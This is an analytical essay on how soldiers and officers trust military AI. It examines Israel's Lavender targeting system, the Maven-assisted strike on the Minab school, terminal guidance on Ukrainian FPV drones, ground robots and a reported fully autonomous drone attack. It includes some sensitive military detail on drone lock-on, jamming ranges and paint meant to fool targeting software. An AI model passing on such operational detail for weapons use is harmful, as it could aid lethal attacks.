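The best-known account of a targeting decision aid is *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian website +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. It draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war in Gaza.

According to these officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns the characteristics of known militants from intelligence data, then looks for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Anyone who scores above a threshold becomes a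 potential target. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerts officers when a man marked as a target enters his family's home.

Before the war, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers cross-checked the evidence against each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing, however junior. Four of the officers said Lavender marked some 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

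The officers said that for junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, because the military wings have no women. A reviewer could check this by listening to the target's voice. B., a senior officer, said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Each strike still needed an estimate of civilian deaths, but two officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

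The 20-second figure is the most famous detail in the investigation, but it seems to come from B. alone. All six officers were anonymous, and they may have had reasons to shift responsibility to a machine or to their superiors. But some of what they said incriminated them. One officer admitted personally authorising the bombing of hundreds of homes.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the IDF denied having any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone might be one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's description of Lavender as "simply a database". The IDF also told +972 Magazine that an analyst must independently verify every target. It told the Guardian that it attacks only military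 targets and follows the rules on proportionality.

The claim that no system makes such predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the colonel who ran Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and people made the final decisions. He also said the software had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021.

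The claim about independent checks is harder to test. Both accounts would be partly true if a written directive required the checks while officers under pressure did something much quicker. But the officers said the army had explicitly approved skipping the checks, and only the orders themselves could show whether it did.

Later work has criticised the tools but has not supplied the missing orders. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It attributes the short reviews to automation bias, pressure for targets and fatigue.

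### What the 90% figure could tell the officers

A sample of several hundred is large enough to give a useful estimate of accuracy. If the staff checked 300 targets chosen at random and 90% were right, the true accuracy was probably between 86% and 93%. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked.

But the estimate was valid only for the threshold the staff used when they took the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that broader definitions of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that Lavender was right about 90% of the first 20,000 people and 60% of the next 17,000. Its average accuracy would fall to 76%, and it would have wrongly marked 8,800 people.

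The staff who checked the sample may also have counted some civilians as correct targets. Hamas governed Gaza, so a person could have a link to it without being a fighter. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data science team said that the system's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The staff checking the sample may have used an equally loose definition of a militant.

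The check for men could catch Lavender's mistakes only when the person marked was a woman. Officers said Lavender had marked militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had been given a militant's old phone, and the reviewer would have approved any of them who were men.

### Overtrust, time pressure and policy

A 20-second review may reflect automation bias, where the reviewer believes the software is more reliable than it is. A reviewer who doubts the software may also approve its output because there is no time to check it. Or the army may know roughly how often the software is wrong and accept the consequences, so that even a reviewer who trusts the software exactly as much as its accuracy warrants approves almost everything.

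The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers trust the software too much, teaching them about its errors would help. If they lack time, an army needs more reviewers or fewer targets. Neither change would do much if the army has knowingly accepted the errors, because the reviewers would still be following their orders.

Most of the testimony about Lavender points to policy. The officers knew about the 10% error rate, and one said that mistakes "were treated statistically". Another defended the system by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, and that in war one accepts the margin of error and the risk of killing civilians. He could hold this view of how many wrongful deaths were acceptable without overestimating Lavender's accuracy.

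Analysts were also under real time pressure. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. But commanders had set this pace themselves. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours of work. At 20 minutes each, 50 analysts working ten hours a day would need about 25 days. That would have slowed the bombing, but it was feasible for a large army. The alert that a man had arrived home did create some urgency, but analysts could have checked who he was beforehand.

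B.'s account also shows signs of overtrust. He said reviewers made fuller checks at first but dropped them once Lavender seemed to get most targets right. He had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This might have been reasonable, since a grieving soldier may judge badly. If B. also relied on the 90% figure after the threshold fell, he trusted Lavender too much, but he knew that a broader definition brought in people who posed little danger to soldiers.

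Other officers were sceptical. One said nobody could rely completely on software that matched phone numbers to people, because Gazans constantly changed phones or gave them away. Such doubts would not have affected the decision of a reviewer whose only task was to confirm that the target was a man.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The US military's main targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Senior officials have said that the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, cutting hours or days of work to minutes. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* cites a government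 legal brief saying that the language model Grok was part of Maven during the Iran operations. There is no public information on what part, if any, a language model played in choosing a particular target.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer than that on each target, because many could review targets at once and planners had prepared some of them before the war.

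One missile strike that day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher toll, 168 children and 14 adults, according to the US broadcaster KEYT.

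The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that watchtowers had gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. These changes were at least nine years old or visible from above, so better checking could have revealed that the building was no longer part of the base.

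The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, O'Connor notes. KEYT reported that investigators had submitted the findings to CENTCOM in April. An official blamed the delay on a need to look further into failures that went back years. In July, lawmakers called for the findings to be released, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

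### What unnamed officials allege

The findings have not been published, so most public explanations of the mistake come from anonymous sources. Other evidence supports some of their claims more strongly than the rest.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. People who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times said that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, had referred the building to CENTCOM with a code that labelled it as military. Sources also told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error. The satellite images are consistent with this explanation. The Decoder adds that staff missed an analyst's note about the school because the military's databases were not linked.

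The claim that people ignored warnings rests on narrower evidence from three sources who spoke to CNN. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence. They said senior officials had ignored these alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

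Whether staff relied too much on AI is more disputed. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted such recommendations too much. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigators found reliance on AI. Without the investigators' report, outsiders can't tell how they reached that finding, or whether the staff who trusted Maven too much were the ones who approved this target. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, and said the school was a target selected in advance.

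Palantir has replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. That could be true even if officers overtrusted Maven, because software working as designed can still pass on a wrong label. By November, the company was emphasising the protection of civilians, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked to the challenge it faced in a divided Washington.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. Even if he is right, it doesn't answer the allegation that this person trusted Maven too much. GZERO Media makes a fairer point in Maven's defence, that people blame AI even when there is no evidence that anyone used it. Members of Congress asked about Maven's role within days of the strike, long before Bloomberg's sources connected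 Maven to the school.

### Whether anyone trusted Maven too much

Maven's recommendation may have come from the DIA's label and added nothing to what CENTCOM already knew about the building. An officer who saw both might then have thought that two independent sources agreed. Soldiers made a similar mistake in 2003, when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile. An officer who took Maven's recommendation as confirmation would have overtrusted it, but one who simply believed the DIA would have made the same error working from a printed list.

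Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. It says it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. If nobody did, the reviewers trusted the intelligence too much, whether or not they trusted the software.

Maven's speed could have contributed even if nobody overtrusted it. A planner who spends hours on a list has more chances to notice a sports field than one who finishes in minutes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

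Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also greatly reduced a Pentagon office whose staff had the job of challenging those assumptions. Congress created the office in 2022 to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. In *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, Schwartz quotes NPR as reporting that CENTCOM had one person working on preventing such attacks when the war began. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike and linked their absence partly to the cuts.

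On present evidence, bad data and missing checks explain Minab better than overtrust in AI does. The allegation of overtrust is still plausible, and it comes from people close to the inquiry. If they are right, the cuts made overtrust more dangerous because fewer people were left to catch the mistake.

### Ignored alerts and distrusted software

If CNN's sources are right, staff at Minab accepted a wrong label but dismissed an automated alert that would have led them to question it. That is nearly the opposite of automation bias. It isn't clear whether the platform that issued the alerts was part of Maven.

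The word "expediency" suggests that officials were short of time or had decided to take the risk. They may also have seen too many alerts to take each one seriously, which is the false-alarm problem that Parasuraman and Riley described. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 targets carry an alert about old intelligence, but only eight of those 800 have become civilian sites. A reviewer who investigated every alert would find nothing wrong 99% of the time and might soon stop looking. But 40 analysts, each taking half an hour per alert, could check all 800 in ten hours, and preventing eight mistaken strikes on civilian sites would easily justify the work.

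Some distrust of targeting software has been well founded. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, while human analysts identified 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. An analyst who overruled the software then was not necessarily showing algorithm aversion, because the analyst was likely to be better at the task. These figures may be out of date, and they measure how well Maven recognised objects in images, so they don't cover wrong labels that came from a database.

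The same article quotes Ukrainian drone makers who doubted automatic targeting. One of them, Matviyuk, said it captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. Manufacturers may have commercial reasons for their views, but Matviyuk's complaint is specific enough to test.

### Records that would separate the explanations

An army could learn a lot by recording how long each review took, what evidence the reviewer opened, how many other targets were waiting and whether the reviewer rejected the target. It would also need its orders and the reviewers' own estimates of the software's error rate, preferably from before anything went wrong.

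| Explanation | What the review logs would show | What other records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | Reviewers skip available evidence even when they have time to look | Reviewers underestimate the error rate |
| Time pressure | Reviews get longer, and reviewers catch more errors, when the pace slows | Quotas, deadlines or requests for more staff |
| Policy | Reviews stay short even when the pace slows | Orders that waive checks or accept a known error rate |

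The explanations can overlap. A commander who waived checks because of an inflated accuracy figure, for instance, would be overtrusting the software when setting the policy. To find out whether this happened, investigators would have to establish who or what the strikes hit, then compare the software's real error rate with the figure the commander relied on. Lewis argues that a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of the operations that involve them.

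In Gaza, the most useful records would be each target's score, the threshold on that day and the evidence the reviewer saw. If the army allowed more time for senior targets than for junior ones, comparing the two would help show the effect of time pressure. Days with few targets would be a less reliable test, because B. said that superiors were demanding more and that the army lowered the threshold when it ran out of targets.

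For Minab, the records should show whether Maven had any basis for recommending the site beyond the DIA's label, how old the images on the screen were, and who dismissed the alerts. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Logs from before the strike would be more reliable than those interviews or Palantir's account, because someone who helped to kill more than a hundred children by mistake has a strong reason to say that the software seemed trustworthy, and Palantir has a strong reason to blame its users.

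## Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones mostly find the target themselves and have software complete the attack, whereas in Gaza and Iran software suggested targets and people checked them. Soldiers call these first-person-view (FPV) drones because the pilot steers by live video from an onboard camera. Most fly into the target with an explosive charge. Both armies jam the radio link between pilot and drone, so manufacturers have added terminal guidance, which can steer the drone through the last part of its flight without the pilot.

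Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, studied how Ukrainians use this software for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

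### From lock-on to impact

Manufacturers told Bondar that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used guidance systems. The pilot enters a PIN to activate it, then flies the drone towards the front by hand. The screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the link weakens, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. After finding a target and confirming it by eye, the pilot locks on, and the drone flies itself to the selected point. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards, for example, the thinnest armour on a tank.

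A module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, works much the same way and costs $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target across the picture and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Software that tracks only a patch of pixels can lose a truck that drives into shadow, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

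Guidance helps because a portable Russian jammer typically covers only 200 to 300 metres around whatever it protects, and a pilot can lock on from farther away. A drone flying at 60 km/h would take 18 seconds to cross 300 metres of jamming. During that time the pilot cannot see the drone's video or steer. If a civilian car pulled up beside the target, or someone radioed that the target was Ukrainian, nobody could call off the attack.

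The pilot decides where to search, what to attack and when to hand over control. This keeps a human in the loop, but the pilot may be unable to withdraw approval after giving it, whereas a Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight.

Locking on early avoids the jamming but makes mistakes more likely. "Jack", a drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection becomes much less reliable when a target fills only a few pixels. Mex, a pilot quoted in Pavlov and Hunder's *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (Reuters, 2025), said his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he placed his marker from 2 or 3 kilometres away, he said, the system would adjust to the car. He then doesn't have to aim precisely, but if two cars were close together, the software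 might lock onto the wrong one.

### Where the hit rates come from

Operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded only 10–15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots typically managed 30–50%. She reports that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

The study supports this by saying that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. Their agreement would be good evidence if each had counted their own flights, but much weaker if they were repeating a number they had all heard. A similar number was already circulating in 2024, when The Christian Science Monitor carried a Reuters report in which an official predicted hit rates of about 80% with AI.

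Several other figures come from people with drones or software to sell. The founder of The Fourth Law, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that his products had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%, but called these results preliminary. According to DroneXL (2026), a figure of over 70% for the Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company, comes from a sales pamphlet. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that a front-line unit's first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit. With only ten launches, the true hit rate could be as low as 69% (at 95% confidence), and the result applies only to conditions like those of the trial. Bondar herself told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

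A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones credited the Hornet, a partly autonomous model, with a "success rate above 80%", according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The channel had no reason to advertise a Ukrainian product, though it may have wanted to alarm Russian commanders into acting. Russians would also notice drones that hit their trucks more readily than those that crashed in a field, which could inflate the estimate.

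Accurate figures can mislead if they count different flights. In a hypothetical example, a unit launches 100 unguided drones and loses 40 before the pilot sees a target. Of the other 60, 20 hit. The unit then launches 100 guided drones and again loses 40 early, but 48 of the remaining 60 hit. Guidance has raised hits from 20 to 48 per 100 launches, a factor of 2.4. Comparing the 20% hit rate for all unguided launches with the 80% hit rate for guided drones that got within sight of a target would wrongly suggest a fourfold improvement.

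A hit does not necessarily destroy the tank, because guided drones strike within what operators call a "reasonable radius". The improvement from guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. The CSIS study's estimate that guidance makes success three to four times more likely fits a pilot who starts at 20%. A pilot who starts at 10% would improve seven- or eightfold, and one who already hits 30 to 50% would improve less than threefold.

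Terminal guidance very probably helps a good deal against targets protected by jamming, because an unguided drone that loses its pilot's signal near the end of its flight will usually miss. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russians, in which a Ukrainian drone locked on and kept going after its signal failed. A unit could measure the benefit by having the same pilots attack similar targets with guidance switched on for a random half of the flights, and counting every drone launched.

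### Trusting the software to follow but not to choose

The soldiers Bondar spoke to did not want guidance software to pick targets. She told Nover for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that people in every branch of the military she had talked with said "we don't trust technology yet, so humans have to be in the loop". A drone could already carry one chip that recognised targets and another that flew it to them, but units did not let such a drone attack by itself because it made too many mistakes. In one case, software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error decided they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

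Bondar described the human's role as a safety measure more than an ethical one. If she is right, users may give up that role once they think the software makes few enough mistakes. Someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill would still object, however accurate the software became.

The software's performance seems to justify the distrust. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained mostly on footage from cheap analogue cameras could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. An anonymous officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. The CSIS study, by contrast, says AI can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive people. The two accounts may concern different systems,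 but the officer's carries more weight than a manufacturer's praise because he was criticising his own side's software.

A German manufacturer, Merlin Hipp, told Euromaidan Press that his model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty, and showed images of vehicles with a percentage above each. Such percentages are usually the model's confidence scores. Someone would have to check how often labels marked 80% were correct to know whether an operator should believe them.

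Soldiers found it easier to trust software that followed a target they had chosen. Mex told Reuters that a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without guidance. The unit that tested The Fourth Law's module had been sceptical, but a soldier in the trial said they immediately saw that it could track a moving target from 400 metres. A pilot can sensibly trust a drone to follow a truck without trusting it to identify which side the truck belongs to. Bomb disposal technicians in Iraq made similar distinctions about their robots.

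Pilots have said less in public about when they leave guidance off, but its limits suggest when they might. VGI-9 is good at reaching a tank but does not guarantee a hit on the tank's weakest point, so a skilled pilot with a clear link has a reason to fly by hand. When the target is moving fast and the video lags by two or three seconds, guidance may be the only way to hit it.

### Jamming, manpower and feedback

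A pilot who expects to lose the link near the target will probably miss without automated guidance, and so may use it without trusting it much. How often pilots switch it on when their link is good would be better evidence of trust.

The shortage of soldiers also encourages reliance on automation. Russia has about three times as much manpower as Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day. Someone with so little training may have no other way to hit a moving target, and may have too little experience to notice when guidance is going wrong. *Interceptor Training and Employment* (2026), a white paper on drones that intercept other drones, warns that terminal guidance and other AI aids cannot replace basic skills. "Walrus", a drone developer for the National Guard, hopes that one operator will be able to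 control strikes on several targets at once. That would require fewer soldiers but leave the operator less attention for checking each target.

Manufacturers also learn quickly from users, which can restore trust after a failure. Skydio, an American company, told Bondar that its X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies and that Russian jamming had damaged its reputation with Ukrainian forces. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build the X10D, which is more resistant to jamming. Skydio says it has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, which suggests it won back some users, though donors and officials also influence what soldiers receive.

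Fast development also makes experience go out of date. A pilot who trusts a system today may later find that an update or a new Russian countermeasure has made it worse. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) shows a Russian vehicle painted with zebra stripes to confuse targeting software. Russian troops evidently think the software is worth trying to fool, though the paint may not work.

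Pilots also get the least feedback when the drone guides itself, because jamming cuts both their control and their video. They may not learn whether the drone hit unless another drone is watching.

### Robots that carry supplies and guns

Ukrainian units use ground robots to deliver ammunition, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and attack Russian positions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine deploys combat robots into kill zone, Business Insider says* (2026). Most of the work is transport, because drones, mines and artillery have made resupply one of the most dangerous jobs at the front. Operators usually drive the robots by radio or satellite link, so they have to trust the vehicle and the connection more than any decision-making software.

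Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions from January to 10 June 2026. UNITED24 Media (2026) reports that the monthly total rose from 7,500 in January to 14,000 in May, while the number of units using robots rose from 117 to 230. These figures show growing reliance on robots, but they don't include how many missions succeeded.

Reports of failure vary widely. One Ukrainian officer said that robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. He blamed rough terrain and Russian drones. But a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost only two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an operator's mistake and one to an FPV drone.

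Both accounts could be true, because a robot can fail a mission by getting stuck or turning back without being lost. The units may also have faced very different terrain. With only sixty missions, the commander's true loss rate could have been between about 0.4% and 11.5%, and he chose which missions to mention.

A robot that fails on four trips in five may still be worth sending. One delivery would take five trips on average. If every failure destroyed a $20,000 robot, each delivery would cost about $80,000 in robots. Many commanders would pay that to keep soldiers off the road, provided they had enough robots and the supplies could wait.

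Soldiers interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (UGV stands for unmanned ground vehicle) judged robots model by model. Around 200 models are in use in Ukraine, but the 93rd Brigade uses no more than ten that it trusts and relies mainly on two. Several soldiers harshly criticized foreign machines, which one called "highly expensive, utterly useless". Ordinary driving jolted some enough to trip the safety cut-off switch, and others lost radio control when a friendly drone flew nearby.

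Some failures were the users' fault. Andrei Kushniarou, a battalion commander, had seen operators send robots along the same route for half a year, which made the robots easy targets for Russian drones. A soldier in the 93rd Brigade with the call sign Electric said that the army had no doctrine for ground robots, only the experience of certain successful units. A unit that loses robots through bad planning could easily blame the machines and stop using them.

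Ukrainian forces have also used robots in combat. In December 2024, they attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. In 2025, a robot with a machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). People controlled the machines remotely in both cases, and drones constantly watched the intersection and relayed what they saw to the gun's operator. The commanders therefore trusted human operators who had a good view and a working connection to the machines.

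Ukrainian officials want to show that the robots save lives, partly to keep money and recruits coming. The General Staff says robots have cut personnel casualties by up to 30%, and Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* repeats the figure. Outsiders can't separate the effect of robots from changes in the fighting without knowing which units or months the General Staff compared. Soldiers have interests too. Electric complained about spare parts and training, and also said, "We need money. A lot." Complaints about specific faults, such as the cut-off switch, are more useful than overall totals because other users can check them.

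### Carrying the wounded

One brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers, according to War on the Rocks. The robots cross exposed ground in place of stretcher teams. Lyuba Shipovich, who works with Ukrainian units on ground robots, told Small Wars Journal that evacuations also need artillery, drones and manoeuvres to distract the enemy. How often a robot succeeds therefore depends partly on how much protection it has.

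The people who send these robots have said much more in public than the soldiers who ride on them. A wounded soldier is very vulnerable if the robot fails, since he may be unable to steer it or get off. Agreeing to ride would be weak evidence of trust if his alternative was to stay bleeding in a trench. Interviews with survivors would help, but would leave out anyone who died because a robot failed.

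A casualty and his commander could also disagree without either misjudging the robot. In an invented example, a casualty has a 15% chance of dying on a robot and a 10% chance on a stretcher, where the hit that kills him would also kill two bearers. The commander should expect 0.15 deaths per trip with the robot and 0.30 with the stretcher, so he would send the robot. The casualty, thinking only of himself, would prefer the stretcher. A survey that found patients warier of robots than commanders were would therefore not prove that patients trusted robots too little.

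### The 2024 autonomous test

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had already used drones that chose their own targets. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that ten quadcopters had flown to an area near the front, switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the reported losses were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

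The account depends on Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). There was no video from the ten drones, so the later flight could find bodies but not show for certain what had killed them, and no one could tell which objects the software had misidentified or missed.

Retellings differ over where and when the test took place. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) places it near Bakhmut, and the journal's later article places it near Chasiv Yar, a nearby town. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) sets it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. This is harder to reconcile with a date in mid-2024, because Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023 and Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar a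 year later. Either the date or the mention of a counteroffensive may be wrong.

Sources also disagree about which rule, if any, the test would have broken. Tom's Hardware says Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage, and that officials at the event mentioned talks about relaxing the rules. Small Wars Journal says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception, which would outlaw ordinary terminal guidance if read literally. Bondar told Nover that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI. The ban may be a policy rather than a law, or it may have come after her interview.

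If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy described, the people who launched the drones had to trust that the drones would stay inside the area and that only Russians were there, but not that the software could tell Russians from Ukrainians. Craig S. Smith explains in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that a commander can more easily justify such an attack on an empty stretch of the front than in a city. But nobody could have stopped the drones from attacking a Ukrainian patrol that strayed into the area.

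Kokhanovskyy's test was reportedly a one-off. An academic interviewed by New Scientist concluded that keeping people in the loop must have proved more effective. That is possible, but Ukraine could also have stopped for legal or political reasons, or carried on in secret.

### Russian drones

Russian forces use terminal guidance too. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a light attack drone, the Tyuvik, that its developers say can strike autonomously after an operator picks the target. Russia announced serial production in May 2025. The developers' description is little evidence of how far Russian pilots trust the drone.

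In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three Ukrainians. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage.

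The computer alone is weak evidence that the drone chose its own target, because the Vector reconnaissance drones that Ukraine uses carry the same type, and their manufacturer insists on keeping people in the loop. The software is stronger evidence because it can show what the drone was able to recognise. Investigators would also have to rule out that an operator selected the target before the final approach.

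## Trials with robotic vehicles, a robot dog and automatic collision avoidance

When a robot fails at the front in Ukraine, outsiders often can't tell whether the machine, its operator or the enemy was at fault. Away from combat, researchers can watch people use a machine, note its faults and question everyone right afterwards. The US Army has done this with armed robotic vehicles and a four-legged robot. The US Air Force has studied its pilots' trust in software that takes the controls of a fighter jet to stop it hitting the ground.

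### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

In 2020, a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed, uncrewed vehicles, controlling them from inside crewed armoured vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied eight soldiers who were operators and gunners of the robotic vehicles and four who crewed the armoured ones. All twelve practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

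In the live-fire test, evaluators timed how quickly four robotic vehicle crews found and hit targets. Each crew had seven engagements, each scored out of 100, and needed 70 to qualify. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. The least experienced crew, which was slow to spot targets and to fire, accounted for four of the five failures.

The soldiers trusted the technology much less than these results might suggest. On a scale from 0 to 100, operators of the robotic vehicles rated their trust in their cameras and similar aids at 26 on average, while soldiers in other roles rated theirs between 43 and 52. The crews also rated the robotic vehicle from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Operators gave it 1.6 for trustworthiness and 1.4 for its autonomous abilities, and gunners gave it 3.5 and 2. Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the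 technology, "even with substantial training".

The crews did so much by hand that their good gunnery scores mainly reflect what people could do with the vehicle, and show little about how its automatic functions would have performed. The scores therefore don't prove that the crews were wrong to distrust those functions. Judging whether they trusted them too little would require a count of how often the functions failed, which the study does not give.

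Brewer and colleagues suggest that the soldiers held back because the technology was at an early stage and completely new to them. In reviews after the exercises, soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability. The researchers also suspect that the systems gave too little indication of what had gone wrong when they failed. This explanation is plausible, but immaturity and unfamiliarity call for different remedies. More practice would help soldiers get used to a good system, but soldiers who rightly consider a system unreliable need a better one. Immaturity seems the more likely cause, since these soldiers had already received substantial training. The Army could test this by giving an improved vehicle to equally inexperienced soldiers.

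A third explanation is that soldiers may have taken over to go faster, because the robotic vehicle had a speed limit when it drove itself, partly for safety. A soldier who did this would appear to distrust the automatic driving, even if he thought it worked perfectly.

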